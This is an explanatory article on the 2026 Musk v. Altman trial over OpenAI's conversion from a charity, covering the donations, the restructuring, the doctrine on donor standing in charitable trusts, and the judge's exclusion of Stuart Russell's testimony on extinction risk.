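# The Musk v. OpenAI trial of 2026 and whether courts can address the safety risks of AI

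## How OpenAI's structure became a matter for a court

In *Musk v. Altman*, Elon Musk, the head of the carmaker Tesla, sued OpenAI, the company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, and two people who had founded it with him: Sam Altman, its chief executive, and Greg Brockman, its president. Musk accused them of turning a charity he had helped fund into a business for their own gain. He also sued Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, for helping them. A federal court in Oakland, California, tried the case from 27 April to 18 May 2026, and Musk lost. The nine jurors took less than two hours to agree that he had sued too late, according to Michigan Public's *Jury dismisses all claims in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026), and Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers immediately accepted their finding and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI's leaders had betrayed the charity.

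OpenAI's founders had set it up as a charity partly because they feared what advanced AI could do. The dispute over property and promises was therefore also, indirectly, a dispute over who should control one of the companies building the most capable AI systems. The judge kept the dangers of AI out of the trial. The case concerned OpenAI's corporate structure: which entity owned what, for what purpose, and what its funders had agreed to.

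### A nonprofit, for reasons of safety

The best record of OpenAI's early years is Gonzalez Rogers's order of 15 January 2026, which sent the case to trial and is available on FindLaw as *Musk v. Altman*. It draws on emails, internal notes and sworn testimony. The two sides did not dispute the facts it sets out, but they disagreed about what most of them meant.

Musk, Altman, Brockman, the researcher Ilya Sutskever and several colleagues founded OpenAI, Inc. in December 2015. They had concluded that "someone other than Google" should develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. They made OpenAI a nonprofit, a corporation that has no shareholders and must use its assets for a stated public purpose. Charities answer instead to the attorney general, a state's chief legal officer, who supervises them on the public's behalf. The founders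 agreed that the technology should benefit the public, that OpenAI would seek to open-source it (publish it for others to use), and that the organisation would not exist for anyone's private gain. Musk and Altman became co-chairs.

The founders gave safety as one of their reasons. In their founding announcement, reproduced in *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015), they hoped that AI would be "as broadly and evenly distributed as is possible safely". (The version now on OpenAI's website ends at "as possible", without "safely".) They also wrote that it was hard to imagine how much human-level AI "could damage society if built or used incorrectly", as quoted in The Next Web's *OpenAI is a $1 billion nonprofit dedicated to artificial intelligence research*. On an early "About" page, OpenAI described its work as finding "the path to safe artificial general intelligence". The January order records that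 the founders agreed among themselves that "safety should be a first-class requirement" and that the foundation would own the technology.

This language had less legal weight than one might expect. The specific purpose that the judge quoted for the new corporation was to fund "research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence", and it did not mention safety. When Musk later had to say which terms he had attached to his gifts, he named two, that OpenAI be open source and that it remain a nonprofit. Whether a lab met these terms would not determine how careful it was, and some people who worry about AI risk would consider publishing the most powerful models a hazard in itself. So even a complete victory for Musk would have enforced the founders' chosen safeguard, the nonprofit form, without settling how safely OpenAI built its models.

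### What Musk gave

Musk argued that his donations had created a charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone, called the settlor, gives property for a stated charitable purpose and the recipient must use it for that purpose. Much of the argument before trial was about whether Musk was a settlor and whether a settlor has standing (the right to bring a particular claim before a court).

Accounts differ on how much Musk gave OpenAI. FindLaw's copy of the judge's order gives approximately $38 million, including $5 million a quarter during 2016 and 2017 and $12.7 million for the rent on OpenAI's offices from September 2016 to September 2020. Musk's side used a total of $44 million for the same period, 2016 to 2020, when it asked for an injunction in late 2024. The $45 million in some accounts is a ceiling that OpenAI gave in March 2024, when it said that it had raised less than that from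 him. The judge's figure has the clearest breakdown, and press coverage of the trial mostly followed it. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) describes Musk as "investing" the $38 million, which is a little misleading because he received no shares and, in March 2019, asked Altman to make explicit that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's for-profit arm.

Musk's money reached OpenAI through intermediaries. At first he gave through YC.org, a charity that accepted donations for OpenAI while OpenAI waited for its own tax exemption. Later he used donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity. A donor to such a fund takes a tax deduction immediately, gives up ownership of the money and keeps only the right to advise where it goes. OpenAI's lawyers later argued that Musk had cut his legal tie to the gifts by giving this way.

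### The quarrel over control

By 2017 the founders doubted that donations could pay for AGI. Backers had pledged about $1 billion at launch, but tax filings show that only $133 million had arrived by 2021. Altman, Brockman and Sutskever seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate that could take investors' money. Michigan Public reported that Musk wanted control and the others would not agree.

On 20 September 2017 Musk sent his co-founders an ultimatum: "Either go do something on your own or continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit." He added that he would stop funding OpenAI until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied the next day that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman gave a similar assurance, though his private notes from that autumn suggest otherwise. Early in 2018 Musk proposed that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow", but his co-founders rejected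 the plan.

Each side later based its case on these months. Musk's lawyers cited the assurances as evidence that the others had promised him a charity and kept taking his money on that basis. OpenAI's lawyers replied that Musk had supported a for-profit subsidiary and resented only that OpenAI did so well without him. The emails partly support both accounts. Musk insisted in writing on a "philanthropic endeavor", but he also proposed tying it to a listed car company that he ran.

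Musk resigned from the board on 20 February 2018, citing a possible conflict with Tesla's work on AI. He agreed to go on donating and advising, and over the next three years he paid just under $10 million towards OpenAI's rent. His last payment is dated 14 September 2020.

### The capped-profit company and Microsoft

On 11 March 2019 OpenAI announced a for-profit subsidiary, OpenAI LP. Investors and employees could earn capped returns from it, and anything above the cap would go to the nonprofit. The nonprofit kept legal control through a company that managed OpenAI LP. OpenAI said publicly that the mission would come ahead of investors' returns.

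By OpenAI's own testimony, the cap was "north of $250 billion", and the nonprofit would share in the remainder only after investors and staff had received that much. OpenAI also moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property into the new company. The charity, which had owned a laboratory, now had the right to control a business and a distant claim on its profits. Musk's trial lawyer told the jury that the nonprofit had become a "shell". OpenAI answered that its research required capital on this scale and that the charity still governed everything.

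Microsoft supplied most of the early capital. It had sold OpenAI computing power at a discount since 2016, in exchange for recognition as a sponsor. From 2019 it bought rights to a share of the profits, up to a limit that the parties set afresh in each deal. FindLaw's text of the order gives these terms:

| Date | Microsoft's investment | Limit on its return |
|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | $1 billion | $20 billion |
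| March 2021 | $2 billion | $12 billion |
| January 2023 | $10 billion | $60 billion at first, rising 20 percent a year from January 2025 |

Microsoft added $750 million in late 2024. The first deal allowed it to earn twenty times its stake, and the next two about six times. The contracts that came with the money probably mattered as much as the returns. Under the 2019 agreement, Microsoft built a supercomputer for training OpenAI's models and became the only supplier of cloud computing to the nonprofit and its subsidiary. It also received an exclusive licence to sell one of the models for a year, during which OpenAI could not open-source it. That term is hard to reconcile with the aim of publishing the technology. Musk complained publicly in September 2020 that Microsoft had in essence captured OpenAI, but he maintained that he learned the true extent of the change only in 2023, with the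 $10 billion deal.

### The board dismisses Altman, and he returns

The nonprofit's board still had the formal power to overrule everyone. It used that power on 17 November 2023, when it removed Altman as chief executive, saying he had not been "consistently candid in his communications". Within three days, 745 of OpenAI's 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to resign, and Microsoft had offered Altman and Brockman their own research team. Altman was back on 22 November. Most of the directors who had dismissed him left, and Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, became chairman.

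The episode suggests a limit to what a court could have given Musk. The board's legal right to dismiss Altman was never in serious doubt, yet the board backed down because the staff could leave and Microsoft was ready to hire them. A judge can confirm that a charity controls a company, but she cannot easily make that control effective when the people and the computing power can go elsewhere.

### The restructuring of October 2025

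OpenAI's leaders had wanted to loosen the nonprofit's control for some time. In February 2022 Altman shared plans with Microsoft whose objectives included removing the nonprofit "from formal control to mitigate private benefit risk". (Private benefit is a legal problem that arises when a charity serves insiders or investors.) In December 2024 OpenAI publicly proposed ending the nonprofit's control of the business and scrapping the profit cap. Former employees objected, and so did others, who asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to step in. In May 2025 OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would stay in control after all.

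The final version took effect on 28 October 2025, after both attorneys general had approved it with conditions. The nonprofit was renamed the OpenAI Foundation. The business became OpenAI Group PBC, a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose as well as profit. OpenAI's *Our structure* presents this duty as the difference between a public benefit corporation and a conventional one. The duty is loose because the directors themselves decide how to strike the balance, so much depends on who appoints them. The Foundation appoints all of OpenAI Group's directors and can remove them at any time.

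The Foundation received 26 percent of the shares, Microsoft about 27 percent, and employees and other investors the remaining 47. The Decoder's *OpenAI restructures under new foundation, Microsoft takes 27 percent stake* put Microsoft's stake at around $135 billion, which implies about $500 billion for the whole company and $130 billion for the Foundation's stake. Both stakes shrank as OpenAI raised more money, and by late 2026 the Foundation held about 22.5 percent and Microsoft 23.3.

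In its announcement of the change, *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI maintained that it "remains a nonprofit" with the same mission as in 2015, now attached to one of the richest foundations in the world. The claim has some merit, because the foundation has far more money than donations would ever have brought it, and it kept a power of appointment that the 2024 plan would have taken away. The weak point is the independence of the people who hold that power. As of April 2026, all but one of the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the company they were supposed to oversee.

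### From complaint to trial

An American civil case begins with a complaint, which sets out the plaintiff's account of the facts and the laws the defendant allegedly broke. The defendant can ask the judge to dismiss the case by arguing that the alleged facts, even if true, would not amount to a legal wrong. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. Either side may then ask for summary judgment, a decision without trial, which the judge can grant when no important fact is in real dispute. Otherwise there is a trial and a judgment, and the loser may appeal to a higher court, which mostly looks for errors of law and seldom rehears the evidence. A plaintiff who cannot wait may ask for a preliminary injunction, an order that stops the other side from taking a disputed action until the case is decided.

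Musk went through nearly all of these steps after withdrawing an earlier suit, which he had filed on 29 February 2024 in a California state court in San Francisco. Secondary accounts often misdate that suit. SiliconANGLE's *Federal jury rules against Elon Musk in closely watched OpenAI trial* (2026) gives March 2024, and AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* puts it a year too early. Musk filed the federal case on 5 August 2024. The docket summary in Law360's *Musk v. Altman et al* lists it as a racketeering case, a sign of how broad the complaint was at the start.

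In November 2024 Musk asked for a preliminary injunction to block the conversion to a for-profit. To get one he had to show irreparable harm, harm that a later judgment could not put right. At a hearing in February 2025 Gonzalez Rogers called his claim of such harm a stretch. She refused the injunction the following month but offered an early trial on part of the case. "We intend to accept the Court's offer," Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff said in Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*. The refusal left OpenAI free to restructure while the suit went on, so by the time of the trial Musk was asking the court to undo a finished transaction.

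In April 2025 the judge divided the claims into two phases. The first covered the claims about the charity and the promises made to Musk. The second covered OpenAI's counterclaims against Musk and the antitrust and unfair-competition claims, some of which came from Musk's AI company, xAI. Only the first phase reached the jury in 2026.

OpenAI and Microsoft both moved for summary judgment on that first phase. In January 2026, Gonzalez Rogers denied OpenAI's motion in full, finding real disputes over whether Musk had attached terms to his gifts and over when he discovered, or should have discovered, what OpenAI was doing. She ruled for Microsoft on two claims, but it still had to answer the charge that it had knowingly helped OpenAI's leaders breach their duties. According to AI Law Wiki, Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before jury selection. That left two claims against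 the OpenAI side, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment (unfairly keeping a benefit at someone else's expense).

### The people in the courtroom

The defendants were Altman, Brockman, Microsoft and eighteen entities of OpenAI, which had begun as a single charity. Toberoff and Steven Molo, of MoloLamken, led Musk's legal team. Molo gave the closing argument on 14 May, as Daily Journal's *Musk lawyer says OpenAI built on 'Sam Altman's version of the truth'* (2026) reported. William Savitt and Sarah Eddy of Wachtell, Lipton, Rosen & Katz represented OpenAI, and Russell Cohen of Dechert was among Microsoft's lawyers.

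Gonzalez Rogers seated an advisory jury, an unusual arrangement that let her adopt or reject its verdict, and kept the decision on remedies for herself. In federal court, a party who sues for ordinary damages can usually insist on a jury whose verdict binds the judge. But traditionally the judge alone decides claims to enforce a trust or to make someone hand over wrongful gains (disgorgement). Michigan Public put the possible disgorgement at up to $150 billion, payable to OpenAI's own foundation rather than to Musk. Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed from their posts and the for-profit company dismantled.

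The judge was hearing the first witness on remedies on the morning of 18 May when the clerk handed her a note saying the jury was ready. The jurors had found both claims barred by the statute of limitations, the legal deadline for suing. They therefore did not need to answer the separate question about Microsoft, as Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* explained. Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

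## Who may enforce a charity's purpose

Under the traditional common law, Musk would have had no case. CALI's *Supervision/Enforcement of Charitable Trusts*, a casebook chapter for law students, reproduces the Connecticut Supreme Court's 1997 restatement of the rule that a donor who has completed a gift to a charity has no standing to sue over what the charity does with it. Enforcement was the attorney general's responsibility. Musk's case reached a jury because Gonzalez Rogers held, in March 2025 and again in January 2026, that California had moved away from this rule, and because she thought it an open question whether he had created a trust.

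### The "toss-up" of March 2025

Musk, xAI and Shivon Zilis (a former OpenAI director who also worked for Musk) asked for four prohibitions. In *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025), Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected three of them fairly quickly. The claim that OpenAI and Microsoft had told investors to boycott rivals rested on three newspaper articles, and xAI admitted that it could not produce a statement from a single investor. The two people with seats at both OpenAI and Microsoft had left OpenAI's board before Musk raised the issue. The California statute on self-dealing by a charity's directors gave neither Musk nor Zilis a right to sue, since both had left the organisation. The remaining request was to stop OpenAI from becoming a for-profit.

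To get a preliminary injunction, a plaintiff ordinarily must show that he is likely to win, that he will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours him, and that the order would serve the public interest. Federal courts in the western states also apply a sliding scale. A plaintiff who raises only "serious questions" about the merits may still get the injunction if the hardships tip sharply his way and he meets the other two requirements.

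Musk had no contract or deed of gift, so he relied on emails. In June 2015 Altman described a nonprofit that would work "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all." In April 2016 Musk wrote that the founders had created OpenAI so that no single company or person would control AI. His evidence also included angry messages from 2017 and Altman's assurance that he still liked the nonprofit structure. Gonzalez Rogers found these messages highly suggestive and rejected OpenAI's position that there was no evidence of any conditions. But OpenAI could point to signs that Musk himself had considered turning the organisation into a for-profit. She called his chance of success a "toss-up", which was not enough to justify an order giving him most of what he wanted before a trial.

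Gonzalez Rogers did not analyze the trust claim under the sliding scale, though a toss-up might seem to satisfy it, since a question that could go either way is presumably serious. She treated the other three factors as dependent on the first, because if no trust existed, there was no breach and so no harm to weigh.

If there was a trust, however, she thought that everything else favoured Musk, for reasons unrelated to what OpenAI's models might do. Preventing a breach would serve the public interest, because OpenAI's certificates of incorporation dedicated it to charitable purposes and promised that its technology would benefit the public. An injunction would not be unjust to Altman and Brockman, because they had said they did not intend to use OpenAI to enrich themselves. The harm would be irreparable because donors had taken tax deductions for gifts to a charity, and it would be a serious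 wrong if the public's money then paid for the charity's conversion into a business.

On 10 February 2025, six days after the hearing, Musk's lawyer sent OpenAI's board an offer from a group of buyers to acquire all its assets for $97.375 billion. The judge said that she did not need to consider the offer, but added that it undermined Musk's claim of irreparable harm. The bid was also hard to reconcile with the argument that a charity's assets must never pass into private hands.

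The judge had already told the lawyers that "something is going to trial in this case", according to Law360's *OpenAI Judge Rips Musk's 'Broad' Bid To Block For-Profit* (2025). She thought the full case could not be ready before 2027 or 2028, so she offered a trial in the autumn of 2025 on the trust claim, perhaps with the related contract claims, if the parties postponed everything else. She made the offer because of the public interest at stake and the harm that an unlawful conversion could do. Fortune (2025) concluded that the entire case now depended on whether Musk's gifts had created a charitable trust. The trial did not begin until April 2026.

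### What turns a gift into a trust

OpenAI (2025) tried to end the case before trial with a motion for summary judgment, arguing that Musk had no right to enforce a trust and that there was no trust to enforce. Gonzalez Rogers denied the motion three months later in the *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*.

A charitable trust in California requires a settlor who properly shows an intention to create a trust, property for the trust to hold, and a charitable purpose. Nobody has to use the word "trust". If all three are present, a court can order the recipient to keep to the purpose.

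A trust differs from a conditional gift, under which the recipient owns the property outright but forfeits it if it breaks the condition. Forfeiture is the only remedy, so a court will not order the recipient to comply with the condition. When a donor's intention is unclear, judges tend to find a trust, partly because forfeiture is harsh and partly because a donor who wants to benefit the public usually wants someone to be able to enforce the gift's purpose. Musk needed the court to find a trust because he had told it that he kept no right to get his money back, and he wanted OpenAI held to its original form.

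The trust property had to be money or things. Musk also claimed to have contributed time, expertise, reputation and contacts, but OpenAI answered that a person's labour, however valuable, cannot be the property of a trust. It also dismissed his gift of Tesla cars, because Musk had named four employees who should have them and those four got them. The dispute was therefore over the $38 million in cash.

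### Whether a donor can sue

The leading California case is *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians & Surgeons* (Traynor, 1964). In 1961 most of the trustees of a Los Angeles college that had trained osteopaths since 1914 resolved to turn it into a conventional medical school. Three of the 26 trustees sued the rest. The attorney general had reviewed the plan and declined to act because he thought it would not harm the public interest. Traynor held for the California Supreme Court that harm to the public interest was the wrong test. A charity must use its assets for the purpose for which it received them, even if another purpose would also be good. He also held that people other than the attorney general may sue if they have a "sufficient special interest", since an attorney general may never hear of the wrongdoing and has many other things to do.

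*Holt* clearly resembles the OpenAI case, but its plaintiffs were sitting trustees, whereas Musk had left OpenAI's board in 2018. Gonzalez Rogers relied on Traynor's remark that donors have an interest in how a charity uses their gifts, though Traynor did not need the remark to decide the case. OpenAI relied on an older formula that Traynor also quoted, which limited the right to sue to trustees, beneficiaries and people to whom the property might revert.

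She found a closer precedent in a dispute over $1 million that a foundation had given UCLA for a professorship in heart and chest surgery, with detailed requirements for whoever held it. If UCLA did not meet them, the money would go to the medical school at UC San Francisco. The foundation sued in 2003, alleging that UCLA had chosen someone unqualified. UCLA argued that only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust, but it lost.

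Gonzalez Rogers cited *L.B. Research & Education Foundation v. UCLA Foundation* as an instance of a donor enforcing a trust, which is a generous reading. Vogel (2005) held in that case that the donor had made a conditional contract and had not created a trust. She added that the donor could have sued even if it had created one, because the attorney general's power did not exclude the donor "in this type of case". The passage supports Musk, but it was an alternative ground, in a case with a signed agreement that named the next recipient of the money. OpenAI argued that "this type of case" confined the ruling to donors with a right of reversion. The judge had a good answer to this, since if UCLA had lost, the money would have gone to another university, not back to the donor. *A Charitable Catch-22*, a law-review article on private suits of this kind, describes the ruling as the apparent beginning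 of a move towards donor standing in California.

The rest of the argument concerned the Restatements of Trusts. A Restatement is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, professors and practitioners. It binds no court, but courts often adopt it. The provision on who may enforce a charitable trust changed between editions:

| Edition | Who may sue | The settlor |
|---|---|---|
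| Second Restatement (1959) | The attorney general, a co-trustee, or a person with a special interest | Expressly excluded |
| Third Restatement (2012) | The same people | Expressly included |

If California followed the Third Restatement, Musk could sue simply as the settlor. OpenAI objected that no California court had endorsed the change, which the Third Restatement's own commentary calls a departure from traditional doctrine. It argued that a federal court must apply state law as it stands and cannot predict how it will change. Gonzalez Rogers replied that California had made the Second Restatement part of its trust law in *Holt*, that its courts now consult the Third as an updated version, and that they need not adopt each new edition phrase by phrase.

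Her account of the general practice is right, but the cases she cited do not settle this particular phrase. One of them, a 2022 appeal about the publications of Narcotics Anonymous, quotes the updated provision, but according to the law firm Severson's summary, the plaintiff was not a settlor and lost for lack of standing. She also offered the fallback argument that Musk had a special interest in the trust even if settlors as such could not sue. She drew much of her support for this from the same Third Restatement, whose commentary gives every settlor a special interest, though she added that Musk had kept a right to advise and had some evidence of attaching conditions. If an appeal court reaches the question, OpenAI will have a respectable argument that she went further than existing law.

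Another possible route for Musk was section 5142 of California's Corporations Code, which lets certain people sue over a breach of a charitable trust, including anyone with a "reversionary, contractual, or property interest" in the assets. OpenAI objected that the section's definitions cover only nonprofits organised under California law, and that Delaware law governs its internal affairs because it is a Delaware corporation. The judge answered in a footnote that OpenAI had gathered its assets, kept its headquarters and allegedly broken its duties in California. This addresses the objection about Delaware law but not the one about the section's definitions.

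### Money that passed through other hands

OpenAI's simpler objection was that Musk had never given it any cash. The donations came from YC.org and the donor-advised funds at Vanguard and Fidelity, which already owned the money when they gave it, so any settlor would have been one of them.

The main precedent was *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, decided by the Ninth Circuit in 2022. Philip Pinkert had put money in a donor-advised fund and sued its sponsor over excessive fees. He lost because the fees did not interfere with the right he had kept to advise where his donations went. OpenAI argued that Musk had an even weaker case because he was suing a charity that had received his money through an intermediary, and said that no court had ever let such a donor sue.

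Gonzalez Rogers thought that OpenAI had read *Pinkert* too broadly. Musk was suing the charity that received the gift for breaking the gift's terms, not the fund that had passed it on. He relied on the right to advise, which Pinkert had kept, and he had used it. No one had identified a time when Vanguard, Fidelity or YC.org failed to pass on his money as he asked. The trial court in *Pinkert* had also distinguished that case from suits by donors who had restricted their gifts. Gonzalez Rogers worried, too, that ruling the other way would make a large share of charitable giving very hard to enforce.

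This is persuasive as a description of how people use these funds. But Musk's position required him to have given up the money unconditionally for tax purposes while also having attached conditions that followed it to OpenAI, as his trust claim required. The sponsors' rules did not let him bind them to any condition, and OpenAI said there was no evidence that the sponsors had imposed any themselves. The judge named Musk as the settlor in a one-line footnote that cites the definition, "the person who creates the trust", and did not explain why that description fitted him better than Vanguard. She relied essentially on the practical point that everyone knew whose money it was and what he wanted done with it.

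### A specific purpose or the general one

Under the Restatement, a gift to a charity creates a trust if it is for a specific purpose, but not if it is for the charity's general purposes. The Restatement's example of a gift for a specific purpose is money given to a hospital to support medical research. A charity that receives a general gift must still obey its own charter, but the gift adds nothing to that duty.

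OpenAI argued that Musk's two terms, open source and nonprofit status, were already its public commitments, and that a donor who gives to a charity because he likes its mission has made a general gift. If restating the mission were enough to create a trust, almost any donor would be a settlor. OpenAI's tax returns and audited accounts reported no restricted donations, and Musk had access to them and never objected.

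The judge thought that this required too much of donors. A gift to a research hospital for research creates a trust even though the hospital already does research, so a term does not fail merely because it matches what the charity does anyway. That answers OpenAI's legal point but not the practical worry about thousands of possible plaintiffs. Her only protection against that was a question of fact, since Musk would still have to prove that he had made the two terms conditions of his giving and had not just approved of them. She found a genuine dispute about that and left it for trial.

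The wording of OpenAI's certificate of incorporation would not have made Musk's task easy. The 2015 version said that OpenAI would "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable", which gave it considerable discretion. In April 2020, five months before Musk's last payment, OpenAI removed the words "open source" and said instead that it would seek to "distribute" the technology. Musk's lawyers also suggested that founders should get more latitude than ordinary donors in proving a trust. Gonzalez Rogers called that argument novel and unsupported and did not rule on it.

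In the January order, the judge ruled on standing as a matter of law. She decided only that a reasonable jury could find that the trust existed if it took the evidence in the light most favourable to Musk.

### From 26 claims to three

By November 2024, when Musk amended his complaint and added Zilis and xAI as plaintiffs, it contained 26 claims. OpenAI called it a "kitchen-sink lawsuit". In its motion it listed thirteen of Musk's claims that the judge had dismissed, including breach of an express contract, self-dealing, false advertising and racketeering. The count is not quite a tally of what had gone for good, because versions of a few survived. A false-advertising claim, for example, waited in the second phase with the antitrust claims. The first phase shrank like this:

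| Date | What changed | Left against OpenAI's side | Left against Microsoft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early October 2025 | The judge had ruled on the motions to dismiss | Charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment, implied contract | Aiding and abetting, interference with contract, unjust enrichment |
| 9 October 2025 | Musk gave up implied contract | Charitable trust, fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment | The same three |
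| 15 January 2026 | The judge ruled for Microsoft on two claims | The same four | Aiding and abetting |
| 25 April 2026 | Musk dropped both fraud claims | Charitable trust, unjust enrichment | Aiding and abetting |

The judge ordered Musk to choose between implied contract and unjust enrichment. After he chose unjust enrichment, OpenAI argued that he could no longer have a "contractual interest" in the charity's assets. Musk's lawyers conceded that the choice also ended the claim that Microsoft had interfered with a contract.

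The unjust enrichment claim against OpenAI survived on the theory that the parties had an unwritten understanding and that OpenAI kept the benefit of Musk's money without honouring it. The same claim against Microsoft failed because Musk had given it nothing. To prove aiding and abetting, he had to show that Microsoft actually knew of a breach of duty and gave substantial help. Microsoft's suspicion of a breach would not be enough, but circumstantial evidence could prove that it knew. The strongest evidence was an early 2018 email from Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, who wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He could not imagine that they had paid for an open effort so that others could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back". Microsoft answered that nobody had told it of any duty to Musk, and that OpenAI had represented in each investment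 agreement that it was breaking no obligation to anyone. Gonzalez Rogers held that this contradicted Musk's evidence but did not negate it, so a jury should decide.

Fraud was the last claim Musk dropped, and the one most people would have recognised from his public statements. He would have had to prove that Altman and Brockman knowingly misled him and that he reasonably believed them. His own testimony was a problem on the second point, because he had said under oath that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Breach of trust requires proof of neither. If OpenAI held the money on terms and broke them, it did not matter whether its leaders were sincere in 2017. Dropping fraud made Musk's case easier to prove, at least in principle, but it also made the case depend even more on whether a trust existed.

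### People with an interest and no claim

Before the case narrowed, Encode, a group that campaigns on AI policy, asked to support the injunction in its *Motion for Leave to File Amicus Curiae Brief* (2024). An amicus brief is an argument from someone outside the case who hopes to help the judge decide it. Gonzalez Rogers let Encode file the brief, which addressed the public's interest in who controls a company building potentially dangerous technology.

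Twelve former OpenAI employees, represented by the Harvard law professor Lawrence Lessig, also asked to be heard in the lawsuit on 11 April 2025. They included Daniel Kokotajlo, Jacob Hilton, Richard Ngo and William Saunders, according to NBC San Diego. Unlike Musk, they could describe what the nonprofit structure had meant to the staff. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI employees say Sam Altman misled them* reports that they described the charity's control as a tool OpenAI had used to recruit people, and warned that without it the company would have a reason to race ahead for the benefit of shareholders. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit*, reported that one of them, Todor Markov, called Altman a "person of low integrity".

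The brief was more directly relevant to safety than anything in Musk's emails. In it, people who had worked at OpenAI said that its legal form affected how it would behave under competitive pressure. But these former insiders were not disinterested, and some had already criticised the company in public. They were also predicting what a restructured OpenAI would do, which they could not prove.

In *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss*, Gonzalez Rogers (2025) refused to accept the twelve employees' brief. She wrote that it "contains factual assertions" and did not help with the legal issues before her. The refusal was correct on those terms, because the employees' recollections could not affect the outcome of a motion to dismiss. Encode's brief had offered legal argument instead, and had come earlier, when the public interest was formally part of the test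 for an injunction. After the refusal, the employees' account could enter the case only if one of the parties called them as witnesses.

They could not have sued on Musk's theory. In their filing they claimed a "significant interest" in the litigation, but trust law requires a special interest in the trust, which a settlor has under the January order. They had given OpenAI their work, so its argument that labour is not trust property would have applied more strongly to them than to Musk. Less than two weeks after the filing, several of them signed an open letter about the restructuring, which Fortune reported. The letter was aimed mainly at the attorneys general, who needed no special interest to act, though its organisers also sent it to the nonprofit's board. California's attorney general had refused to join Musk's suit or to let him sue in the state's name.

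The public was in a still weaker position. Traynor had explained in *Holt* that the attorney general has to represent a charity's beneficiaries because they are usually too indefinite a group for any of them to sue. OpenAI's amended certificate states its purpose as ensuring that AGI "benefits all of humanity", a class almost as indefinite as a class can be. Someone who feared being harmed by OpenAI's future systems belonged to that class but had no right to enforce the trust on its behalf. A claim based on the feared harm itself would raise a separate problem of standing. Musk could sue because he had donated money, but only over the terms on which he said he had given it.

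*Holt* also limited how a judge could use evidence about danger. If a charity must keep to its stated purpose even when another use of its assets would benefit the public, OpenAI could not have defended a breach by showing that investors' money made its research safer. Musk also could not have won by showing that the money made the research more dangerous, unless he had made safety a term of his gifts, and safety was not one of the two terms he named.

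## The ruling that kept extinction risk out of the trial

Although safety was not one of Musk's two terms, his lawyers wanted the jury to hear how dangerous AI might be. They hired Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, who co-wrote the standard textbook on AI. Russell has warned for years that the technology could wipe out humanity. *Big Tech execs playing 'Russian roulette' in the AI arms race* (Bove, 2026) reported a new warning from him about ten weeks before the trial.

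In a written order in March 2026, Judge Gonzalez Rogers barred Russell from giving that opinion as expert evidence. When Musk's lawyer raised the matter again on 30 April, she told him the trial was not about the safety of AI.

### OpenAI's motion

Daily Journal's *Musk, OpenAI seek to bar each other's evidence for fraud trial* (2026) reported that both sides filed motions in limine in late February. These motions ask the judge to rule on evidence before it is offered, so that jurors don't hear something they must then be told to disregard. OpenAI asked the judge to exclude Russell entirely. Its lawyers called him a "prominent AI doomer" and his views "dystopian" and "alarmist", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI calls Stuart Russell a "doomer" in court*. They also argued that fears of an AI race at the expense of safety were irrelevant to the case.

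The Midas Project, a civil society group, accused OpenAI of hypocrisy. The group had its own quarrel with the company, which had sent it a sweeping subpoena during the lawsuit. The group pointed out that Altman and Russell had both signed a 2023 statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Center for AI Safety, which published the statement, also lists Mira Murati, then OpenAI's chief technology officer, and Tony Wu, a co-founder of Musk's company xAI, among the signatories. The Midas Project added that OpenAI had written the fear of a reckless race to AGI into its own charter.

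The accusation is fair about the race but weaker about extinction, because a person can consistently believe both that the risk deserves the world's attention and that nobody has a scientific basis for putting a percentage on it. OpenAI's lawyer made roughly the second point at a hearing on 13 March.

Local News Matters reported that OpenAI accepted Russell's credentials but described his opinions as personal views without adequate scientific support. The judge said she would probably let him testify. OpenAI's lawyer then asked her to at least stop him from telling the jury that AGI could be an existential risk. The lawyer said Russell had put that risk at 1 to 3 percent a year over ten years, with no scientific basis, and that jurors who heard this might start to worry about themselves and their families. Musk's lawyers did not defend any figure, but said Russell had cited industry leaders'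 estimates only to support his view that the risk existed. The judge agreed to look at the question again.

### What 1 to 3 percent a year means

If the annual risk p is the same every year and the years are independent, the chance of surviving ten years is (1 − p)¹⁰. At 1 percent a year, 0.99¹⁰ is about 0.904, so the chance of extinction within the decade is 9.6 percent. At 3 percent, 0.97¹⁰ is about 0.737, and the chance of extinction is 26.3 percent.

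The assumption of independence matters a good deal. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that AI carries a 30 percent risk of extinction every year, and a 90 percent chance that it carries none. The risk in the first year is still 3 percent, but the risk over ten years is just under 10 percent, because most of the uncertainty is about whether AI is dangerous at all. So an annual figure is little use for estimating the risk over a decade without a model of how the risk behaves.

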